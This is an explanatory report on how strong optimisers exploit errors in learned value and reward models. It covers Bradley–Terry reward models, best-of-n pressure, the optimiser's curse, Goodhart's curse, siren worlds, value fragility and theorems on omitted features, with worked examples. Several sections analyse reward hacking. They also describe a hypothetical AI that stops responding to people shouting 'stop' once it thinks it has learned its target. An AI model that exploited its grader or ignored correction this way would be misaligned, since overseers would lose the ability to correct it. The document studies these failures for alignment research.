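# How a strong optimiser can exploit errors in a learned model of human morality

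## Value models, proxies and optimisation: the background

A value model is a machine-learning model that takes an action, an outcome or a piece of text and returns a score for how good people would judge it to be. Developers build such models because the qualities they want from an AI system, such as honesty or kindness, are hard to define in code, although most people can recognise them in an example. A value model learns from human judgements and then scores new examples in place of the human judges. It can score millions of outputs, far more than any panel of people could read, and developers can use the scores to train or steer another system.

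Let V denote true values, meaning what people actually value, written as a function over actions or outcomes, though not everyone accepts that such a function exists. Let U denote the proxy, the measurable or learned substitute for V that a system optimises. Raising U raises V where the two agree, but a system that searches hard for high U may end up choosing actions or outcomes that U overrates. Researchers disagree about how often that would happen and how much harm it would do, and much of the disagreement depends on how value models work.

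### Kinds of value model

The simplest kind of value model is a classifier of moral judgement. It takes a description of an action, such as reading a sister's diary to find out what she wants for her birthday, and returns the probability that people would call it acceptable. Chatbot operators use similar classifiers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a classifier estimates the probability that a draft reply is acceptable, and a separate rule decides whether to show the reply, refuse, try again or call in a human.

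A reward model learns from comparisons instead of labels. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to give that reply a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, which starts from an ordinary language model and adds a small final layer that outputs a single number. Developers then use that number as the reward when they train a second language model by trial and error, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a "value function" predicts how much reward is still to come, which is different from a value model in the sense used here.

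Language models can also grade answers against written principles. In the simplest version, the developer gives a language model some instructions and two answers and asks which answer is better. Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the verdicts can supply the comparisons for training a reward model or serve directly as the reward.

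Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a much more detailed grader. They turned the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, such as overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts and giving excessively harsh feedback. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores, and the experiments used the 89 criteria relevant to their prompts. Sycophancy, meaning agreeing with users to please them, can't be judged from a single reply, so the grader compared each reply with a new one to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The model being trained was also the grader.

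### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j:

P(i preferred to j) = e^U(i) / (e^U(i) + e^U(j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(i) − U(j)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training uses the same formula to infer scores from annotators' choices. For each pair in the data, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice, and training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The penalty is about 0.13 for a pair the model ranks correctly by a gap of 2, and about 2.13 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same gap.

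The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing scores across prompts is risky. This is harmless when choosing the best reply to one prompt, because the reward model then only needs to put the replies in the right order, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) stresses. But a system that picks one reply out of a thousand depends on the order among the top few, and the annotators may never have compared replies like those.

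U fails to capture all of V for several reasons. Annotators judge what they notice in the time they have. The Bradley–Terry formula treats their choices as noisy readings of one underlying quality, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this a "local approximation" to a complex process. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) mainly blame compression, because reducing truthfulness, tone and safety to one number can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem, since U then approximates another model's approximation of what people want. Gaebler and colleagues found a mismatch between U and V in their own fitted weights, which rewarded sycophancy. They could penalise this behaviour because they could read the weights, which an ordinary reward model does not list for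 inspection. The models they then trained became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

An error in U matters most when an optimiser can exploit it. It can do so only if the value model scores an input far above its true value and the optimiser can reach that input.

### Optimisation pressure

A wrong score does damage only once something selects on it. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that selection. It is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where a developer draws n outputs from an unoptimised system, scores each with U, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no selection, and raising n increases the pressure without requiring any other change to the system. Developers can apply the procedure while a system is in use or during training. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and trained their models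 to imitate those candidates.

Researchers usually express the pressure as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output that the optimised system might produce, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

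KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1000. Each tenfold increase in sampling therefore adds only a little over 2 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not, as many earlier papers had assumed, an equality. It is close to exact when every single output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is often a fair description of long texts. It fails badly for small menus. If a system has just two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes.

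Reinforcement learning instead changes the system's output probabilities directly. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting system. The lighter the penalty, the further the system can move from its starting point to raise its score.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

People often say that a value model "generalises badly", and the phrase covers at least three different problems.

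A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples along with the real pattern. Developers can detect this by testing the model on held-back comparisons from the same source. Lambert notes that most teams try to prevent it by showing a reward model each comparison only once.

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Testing on held-back data from the training source cannot reveal it. A reward model trained on polite customer questions may be accurate on all of them but unreliable on medical emergencies. The optimiser also causes shift. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a system towards outputs that were rare or absent in the value model's training data.

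An adversarial input is one that a person or process has found by searching for inputs that make a model's output badly wrong. *Lecture 9*, from the slides that accompany Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, gives the example of replies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because these happen to trigger a high score left over from the reward model's training. Average accuracy offers little protection, because a search can try far more inputs than any test set contains and needs to find only one that works. Even a model that is right on 99.9 per cent of a test set can still have adversarial inputs.

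### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The worry also arises outside machine learning. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. This is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this rule. The paper's own examples are mostly about wind speeds and school tests, but the moral examples below illustrate the same mechanisms.

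Regressional Goodhart results from random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy U equals the true value V plus a random error, and a foundation uses U to pick the best of several thousand charitable projects. The winner is probably a good project, but its score is probably too high, because picking the highest score favours lucky errors as well as merit. If true value and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a project's true value is on average half as far from the mean as its score. With a mean of 50, a project that scores 70 is worth about 60. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this simple form it is fairly mild, because projects with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest.

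Extremal Goodhart can have worse consequences. It occurs when selection pushes into a region where the relationship between U and V no longer holds, either because the model was too simple or because the world works differently there. In ordinary cases, people approve of actions in proportion to how much suffering they prevent. A value model that learned this relationship as linear would give its highest score to permanently sedating everyone.

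Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Organisations that treat people fairly tend to receive few complaints, so the number of complaints is a reasonable sign of fairness as long as nobody tries to lower it directly. A manager who makes the complaints form harder to find will reduce the number of complaints without making the treatment any fairer.

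Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with aims of its own. If a charity uses a value model to rank appeals for help, some applicants will learn which phrases score well, and the ranking will come to measure skill in writing appeals. Manheim and Garrabrant's category includes the "cobra effect", in which the regulator creates the problem by paying agents according to the measure. Training an AI system on a reward model looks rather similar, although researchers disagree about whether the trained system adopts the score as a goal or only learns habits that happened to score well.

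### An example with three outputs

Gans gives a small numerical case in which a proxy is useful and optimising it is harmful. A system can give three replies to a prompt:

| Reply | Probability | True acceptability (V) | Proxy score (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious feature that reply C has a lot of. Without optimisation, the average acceptability is 0.743. Gans then applies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and shows that, as the penalty approaches zero, the system comes to give reply C every time and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

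The same numbers work for best-of-n, though this extension is this report's own calculation and not from Gans's paper. Best-of-n returns C if any of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. It returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49^n. Otherwise it returns A. The average acceptability is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n.

| n | Chance of returning C | Average U | Average V |
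|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, extra draws mostly replace B with A, and true acceptability, V, rises. By n = 4, reply B has nearly disappeared, and further draws mainly raise the chance of finding C. From n = 19, the result is worse than with no selection. The proxy score, U, rises throughout, so anyone watching only U would see steady improvement. Over-optimisation is the later stage, in which U still rises while V falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

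By ordinary standards this is a good proxy. On the unoptimised system's outputs, its correlation with true acceptability is about 0.88, and it ranks roughly 92 per cent of pairs of different replies correctly (again the present author's arithmetic). The problem comes entirely from reply C, which appears twice in a hundred draws. The result is also sensitive to C's exact score. Had C scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, more sampling would have led to A, and average acceptability would have climbed towards 0.9. The outcome depends on whether the error lies at the very top of the ranking.

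Researchers hold six main views on how far this applies to real value models. One is that strong search routinely selects for a model's errors, an effect that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's curse. A related view is that human values are too fragile to survive even small errors. Others reply that the damage depends on how the errors are distributed, especially how common extreme ones are. Some critics blame the design and would not build agents that maximise a grader's score. More optimistic researchers expect learned models of human values to become accurate enough, while sceptics doubt that there is an exact V for a model to match. These camps disagree on three questions of fact: whether value models contain exploitable errors, whether optimisers find them, and whether developers can limit optimisation with acceptable trade-offs.

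## The view that strong optimisation seeks out a value model's errors

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the winner's curse, economists' term for the tendency of auction winners to overpay. Suppose several people bid for an item worth $10 to each of them, and each bids an honest estimate that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. None of the bidders is biased, but the highest bid wins, and it probably came from someone who guessed too high.

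A single decision-maker can suffer from the same effect without any rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. They showed that this person should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reasoning is short. Let b be the option that is truly best and c the option that happens to get the highest estimate. Then

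average U(c) ≥ average U(b) = V(b) ≥ average V(c)

The first step holds because c has the highest estimate. The second holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because no option is truly better than b. So the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and the two are equal only if errors never change which option has the highest estimate. An unbiased estimate is right on average for any option picked in advance, but not for one picked because its estimate is high.

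The effect can be large. With three options that are all worth zero, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). Real differences between the options weaken the effect. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

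### When errors change the choice

An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision, because the highest-scoring option may still be the best. The greater danger comes from options whose estimates are unusually noisy. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about AI, illustrates this with an agent that has unbiased estimates of the value of ten actions. Five of the actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

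The article says only that the agent will probably choose a bad action, but the chance is easy to work out. The best-looking good action typically scores about 12. A bad action beats that if its error is above +32, about a third of a standard deviation, which happens 37 per cent of the time. The chance that all five bad actions fall short is therefore about 0.63^5, or 10 per cent, and the agent chooses a bad action the other 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of actions, assuming independent and normally distributed errors, gives these results:

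| Actions of each kind | Chance of choosing a bad one | Typical (median) winning score | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 12 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 61% | 35 | −8.4 |
| 5 | 90% | 93 | −17.1 |
| 10 | 99% | 130 | −19.7 |

As the number of actions of each kind grows, the winning score rises and the actual results get worse. Choosing at random would average −5, so with two or more actions of each kind the agent would do better to ignore its estimates.

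The example depends on the bad actions having the noisier estimates. If all ten estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 100, the agent would choose a bad action only a little over a third of the time, and a longer search would improve its choices. So anyone making the argument must explain why a value model would be least reliable where the options are worst. Yudkowsky argues that value learning works poorly in some regions, and that a search for high scores favours those regions. He also thinks most outcomes far from ordinary life would be bad, because he regards human values as fragile.

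A weaker assumption still leads to a loss, though a smaller one. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty projects, fifteen "grounded" and fifteen "speculative". The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative projects. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time. Ignoring the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The loss was serious but not catastrophic, because the speculative projects were no worse on average than the grounded ones.

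Goodhart's curse is the same effect in an AI system that optimises U, and Yudkowsky expects it to grow worse as systems become more powerful and search more options. According to Arbital, it would help if the estimates were very precise, if the best options were better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates, or if the errors were mostly shared between options, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Otherwise, the agent would need good prior knowledge of how valuable its options are likely to be and how noisy its estimates are.

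### The planner as an adversary

This argument applies even to an AI system with no bad intentions. In an agent that plans by search, one component proposes sequences of actions, a second predicts their consequences, and a value model scores the predicted outcomes. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest score. If the value model badly overrates some strange plan, a search for high scores is also a search for that plan. A hostile person looking for adversarial inputs to the value model would follow much the same procedure. The agent can exploit the error without recognising it, because its own scoring rates the strange plan as excellent.

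The agent does not need to list its options one by one either. Gradient ascent repeatedly adjusts a plan in whatever direction raises its score under U fastest, whether the increase comes from an error in U or from a part of U that is accurate.

Developers can correct the value model's ratings of the overrated plans they find, but this fixes only those ratings. A more capable planner will consider other plans, and a new environment may allow plans that no one could have tested during training. On this view, good behaviour from a weak planner is poor evidence that a strong planner with the same value model will behave well. Some critics deny that a trained agent would plan to get a high rating from its value model. Their objection concerns the agent's design more than the statistics.

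Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a thought experiment in 2014 that applies the argument to human judges. In it, a malicious AI can only design possible future worlds and show them to people, who decide which one to bring about. The AI would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides enormous suffering. This should be feasible because any human inspection is far simpler than a whole world. Armstrong then argues that the siren world would still be possible without the malicious AI, so an unrestricted search for the world that best passes inspection could still find it.

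Armstrong grants that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its misery. He is at least as worried about "marketing worlds", in which every feature is tuned to impress the inspector, even if nothing in particular is hidden. A world of puppets would score higher than a good world on any test the puppets' controller knew about, because puppets could constantly prove to a hypothetical observer that they were happy, while people in a good world wouldn't spend their days doing so. Extra checks don't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass those checks too.

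The thought experiment assumes a search through every possible world, which no real system could perform. Armstrong points out that a search through a thousand random worlds would almost certainly miss the siren worlds, but would probably miss the very good ones too. Limiting optimisation is therefore one possible response. Smith and Winkler proposed another, which leaves the search unchanged and corrects the scores.

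### Correcting the estimates

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. A decision-maker has the opposite problem, because she knows the estimate and wants the true value. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend starting with a prior, meaning a view of how the true values are likely to be distributed, and using Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. If true values and errors are both normally distributed and independent, the corrected estimate is

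prior mean + α × (U − prior mean), where α = 1 / (1 + (s_error / s_true)²)

Here s_error is the standard deviation of the errors and s_true is that of the true values. In titotal's simulation the prior mean was zero and s_true was 100 lives. s_error was 50 for grounded projects and 200 for speculative ones, so α was 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. An estimate of 250 lives was therefore corrected to 200 for a grounded project but only 50 for a speculative one. With this correction the evaluator chose a grounded project 90 per cent of the time. It picked the better of the two leading candidates, one of each kind, in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent without the correction. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that its author's group published a similar Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

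*AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, proves that the correction removes the curse entirely if the agent's beliefs about the true values and the errors are accurate. The corrected estimates are then right on average given all the scores. Because the choice of a winner depends only on those scores, the winner's corrected estimate is right on average too.

In the ten-action example, the agent's choice depends heavily on how accurately it estimates the size of its errors. Suppose it has a normal prior with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which match the ten true values. If its error estimates are also correct, it lowers a bad action's score of 93 to about −3, leaves a good action's score of 12 almost unchanged, and chooses well. The errors for the bad actions have a standard deviation of 100. If the agent estimates this figure at 30, it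 chooses a bad action about 58 per cent of the time. If it estimates 10, the chance is 88 per cent, almost as high as with no correction.

To apply the correction, one must therefore estimate the spread of the true values and of the errors, usually without being able to observe either directly. titotal reports that GiveWell, which ranks charities, doesn't adjust explicitly for the curse, partly because of such difficulties. Even in controlled experiments, where researchers can measure the noise fairly well, no one method of correction is always best. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several methods in simulations and found that the uncorrected estimate performed best when the treatments differed greatly. When a value model scores unfamiliar moral situations, researchers have much less to calibrate a correction against.

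The AI Safety Camp group calls the result Goodhart's law at a second level. The agent now maximises the value expected under its own beliefs, which is a proxy for the value expected under ideal beliefs, and its search can exploit the gap between them. The group still hopes that the correction would make this gap smaller. The simulations support that hope when the agent's beliefs are roughly right, but an agent that searches very widely is likely to reach options it has little evidence about.

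### An AI that is uncertain about human values

Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, favours the more ambitious proposal of making an AI system uncertain about what people value and letting it keep learning. The system would treat U as its current best guess, avoid actions that might be terrible, and take a person shouting "stop" as evidence that its guess was wrong.

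Yudkowsky's reply depends on distinguishing three things:

- V is what people actually value.
- T is the formal target, the definition of value that the designers give the system in the hope that it means V.
- U is the system's current estimate of T.

As the system learns, U moves closer to T, and errors of that kind tend to disappear. But learning doesn't bring T closer to V, because the system treats T as correct by definition. If T overrates some outcome, further learning will only make the system more confident in choosing it.

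Arbital gives an example in which the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is unsure about T and learns from what people do and say. If someone warns it not to kill the cat, it listens. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out that T recommends giving everyone heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want" under the definition. Shouting "stop" now has no effect, since the system has nothing left to learn about T from human behaviour. The definition was wrong from the beginning, but the system's uncertainty about T protected people until it scanned the brain.

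Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a joke. The designers announce that they have built an AI that optimises their preferences and not its own, and the AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and wants to learn it, but its designers never made it uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

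One could make the system's uncertainty about T permanent, but Yudkowsky objects that the system would then have no reason to respond to human protests, because they would carry no information about T. One could instead have the system avoid anything that might be bad under any plausible account of human values. He expects that a system cautious enough to be safe would hardly ever act, and that its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. The search would then favour cases wrongly judged safe.

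Defenders of the approach have a reasonable answer to the heroin example. If the designers include V among the possibilities the system considers and give it a fair initial probability, enough evidence should lead the system to V, and its confidence would then be justified. They take the example to show the danger of a bad definition of T, not of uncertainty itself. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone can write a definition that includes V, or whether researchers can at least keep improving the definition faster than AI systems become able to exploit it.

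Including V might not be enough if the system acts before it has settled on an answer. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) points out that a mixture of flawed value functions is itself a flawed value function, and withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a system gives equal weight to three candidates for V. One plan scores 100 on the first two and −90 on the third, and another scores 30 on all three. The system chooses the first plan because its average is higher, at about 37, but the result is a disaster if the third candidate is the right one. Demski argues that, without further assumptions, only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any influence on the outcome.

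Armstrong replied in the comments that the danger depends on the shape of the candidate functions. If the true function falls steeply whenever some essential good is lost, and the system knows this, then plans that sacrifice that good will score badly on average even if the true function has a modest weight. In the example above, a score of −900 instead of −90 would rule out the first plan. Demski agreed that such information would help but doubted that it would remove the problem. He also questioned whether there is a true function to include at all.

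### Gaps in the argument

Yudkowsky doesn't present Goodhart's curse as a theorem, and according to Arbital, no one had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which it applies. Arbital gives a counterexample credited to Scott Garrabrant. If U and V are positively correlated and jointly normally distributed, as in the earlier case of the charitable projects, choosing the highest U is still the best way to obtain a high V. In the example of the ten actions, U and V are not jointly normal, because the size of the error depends on the kind of action. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, have since proved that the outcome depends critically on how common extreme errors are.

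The article also describes an AI trained to produce smiles (U) as a proxy for happiness (V). Maximising V would produce somewhat more smiles than usual, but maximising U can destroy V, because the highest possible score might come from filling space with microscopic smiling faces that contain no happiness. A comment beneath the article connects this with adversarial inputs. Garrabrant's example has only two quantities, but an AI that can adjust thousands of details of an outcome has many more ways to raise the score without raising the value.

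Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a case in which optimising a proxy is the right choice. Someone must choose one of several levers, knowing that only one pays out and that they will never see the result. The best policy is to pull the lever most likely to pay, as if that guess were certain. Uncertainty about the goal therefore does not by itself make hard optimisation a mistake. People who fear it also rely on beliefs about human values, such as that these values have many parts and that a large gain in one cannot make up for the loss of another.

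## The view that human values are fragile, so small errors can be catastrophic

Yudkowsky thinks that when an optimiser picks an option its value model overrates, that option will usually be much worse than the best one available. His January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* claims that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.) According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later repost, a good future might still be incomprehensible to people today. He fears that an AI system could leave out one thing that people value, get everything else right, and still produce a dull or empty future.

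Boredom is his best-known example. A civilisation that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it for ever, because nothing in its values would make the billionth repetition worse than the first. A civilisation that placed no value on consciousness might be busy and productive with nobody there to experience it.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, written eleven days earlier, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would mean losing "most of the expected value of the Future". He also calls making such a list a fool's errand, because human nature is too complicated to summarise. For example, people tire of hearing the same story but not of breathing, so a simple rule against repetition would get even boredom wrong.

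The argument is that human values have many parts, and that losing one part loses most of the worth. Someone could accept that values are complex but deny that they are fragile. Suppose a society divides a budget of 1 among ten things it values, and V is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts. An equal division is best and gives a V of 3.16. An optimiser that overlooks one of the ten and divides the budget equally among the other nine still achieves 3.00, a loss of 5 per cent. But if V is the product of the ten amounts, the same oversight reduces it to zero. Fragility therefore depends on how the parts combine. In Yudkowsky's examples they combine more like a product, since joyful behaviour is worth little if nobody is conscious, however much of it there is.

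Some critics doubt that boredom would be so easy to lose. Exploration and accurate beliefs help an agent achieve almost any aim, so something like curiosity might survive in an AI system that nobody had taught to value it. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that an agent exploring for the sake of another aim stops when exploration no longer helps, whereas people go on enjoying new music that is of no use to them. Readers of the essay also questioned how rare acceptable values are. In the thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one commenter argues that evolved creatures are bound to be fragile and to value protecting themselves, but grants that a designed one could value paperclips. Because a value model is designed, this objection gives little reassurance about AI.

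### Missing parts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when a proxy leaves out something people value. In the model, people care about several features of the world, and their utility V rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Each feature has a minimum, and because resources are limited, a cost function determines which combinations of features are possible. The AI system receives a proxy U that depends on only some of these features and rises with each of them.

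Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from U, the function being optimised, is at its minimum in that state. Suppose a missing feature were still above its minimum. The system could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources and leave U unchanged. It could then raise U by spending those resources on a feature that U includes, so the original state could not have been final.

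Their main example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the scores for all four. The squares of these scores can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in U.

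Suppose the site starts with scores of 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, so that V is 16. Optimisation can at first raise V to as much as 20, when all four scores are 5. U then keeps rising, and the site ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for diversity or well-being, which makes V about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, V eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of features they put into the proxy.

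Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem doesn't imply that the final state must be bad. The missing features may matter little, or their minimum levels may be tolerable. They identify compactness as a condition that guarantees harm. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either undesirable or needs more resources than are available. Diminishing returns can produce compactness, because moving resources from one feature to another eventually stops being worthwhile. If compactness holds, then for any level of V, optimising U ends below that level, provided that the minimum of a missing feature is low enough.

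### When an omission does harm

The proviso about minimums weakens this result considerably, as Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows with an example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and V = x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

V is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is U = x. Maximising U reduces y to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and V are both about 4.25. People are worse off than before only if V started above 4.25.

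| Starting point (x, y) | V at the start | V when spare resources run out | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

In the third column, the optimiser has spent all the spare resources on happiness but has not yet cut beauty. V then falls in both cases as the optimiser trades beauty for happiness. People who started at (3, 3) end up worse off than before. Those who started at (2, 2) end up slightly better off, but they would have gained more if the optimiser had stopped earlier.

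Compactness holds for both starting points, so it can't explain the difference. It would guarantee serious harm only if beauty could fall much further. If the minimum for beauty were −100 instead of zero, V would end at about −96. The optimiser would lower beauty that far to gain less than 0.08 in happiness, since x can never exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can obviously fail in a world with such a limit. He replaces it with two other conditions:

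- Minimal Balance: in every possible state where V is at its highest, at least one feature missing from U is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at least one missing feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's.

Together with the theorem on missing features, Minimal Balance implies that optimising U cannot lead to the best possible state. Actual Balance implies that it eventually makes people worse off than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3), because 4.25 is less than 6 but more than 4.

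Some omissions satisfy neither condition and do no harm. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and V = x + 2y. An optimiser that counts only y then does exactly what people would want, because resources spent on y do twice as much good as resources spent on x. Neth nevertheless finds Actual Balance plausible in many real cases. A university department that maximises its number of publications might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers to publish more. If their significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

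Neither condition requires an exact numerical V. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from better to worse, which helps if the numbers are in doubt. But an ordering can't show how large a loss is. Neth's example of a function with a lower limit, V = 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), ranks all states in the same order as x + y. Actual Balance still holds at (3, 3), but V falls only from 0.998 to 0.986. The balance conditions support the claim that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually makes things worse, but not Yudkowsky's stronger claim that it destroys most of what people value.

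Neth again needs numerical values to measure the loss. With V = x + y, the proxy's final state falls 2.4 short of the best possible one. If working out V and maximising it directly would use up more than 2.4 units of value, using the proxy is the better choice. The theorem also covers only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there.

It is unclear how closely this model matches a learned value model. A reward model scores whole replies, and its designers never list the features to include. The closest thing to a missing feature is probably a quality that annotators fail to notice. The theorem also assumes that lowering any one feature frees resources for the others, which may be false of some things people value. If an AI system needs accurate beliefs to make people happy, as the critics of the boredom example suggest, sacrificing accuracy would also reduce happiness, so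 the system would have a reason to preserve accuracy even if U omitted it.

### Wrong weights

A value model may instead include everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight. A simple model of household spending shows how different this can be from an omission. Let x₁ to x_k be the amounts a household spends on k goods, and let V be

V = c₁ ln x₁ + … + c_k ln x_k

where the weights c₁ to c_k add up to 1. Each doubling of the spending on a good adds the same amount to V, and V falls without limit as the spending on any good approaches zero. The best budget divides the money in proportion to the weights. An agent with estimated weights ĉ₁ to ĉ_k will divide it in proportion to those, and the household loses

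c₁ ln(c₁/ĉ₁) + … + c_k ln(c_k/ĉ_k)

This is the KL divergence of the true weights from the estimated ones, used here to measure harm instead of optimisation pressure. The table below shows the losses for two goods whose true weights are equal. Its last column gives the cut in the household's total budget that would do the same harm.

| Estimated weights | Loss in V | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
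| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | 80% |
| 100% and 0% | unlimited | 100% |

Moderate errors in the weights cause little loss, even though the agent maximises its proxy perfectly. The loss becomes severe only when the agent almost ignores one of the goods, and omitting a good entirely causes a greater loss than any finite error. In simulations of this model with several goods, the budgets the agent ranked highest were also the best on average when its estimated weights were typically wrong by a factor of about 3. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, V was highest near the 95th percentile of the agent's ranking and fell sharply above it.

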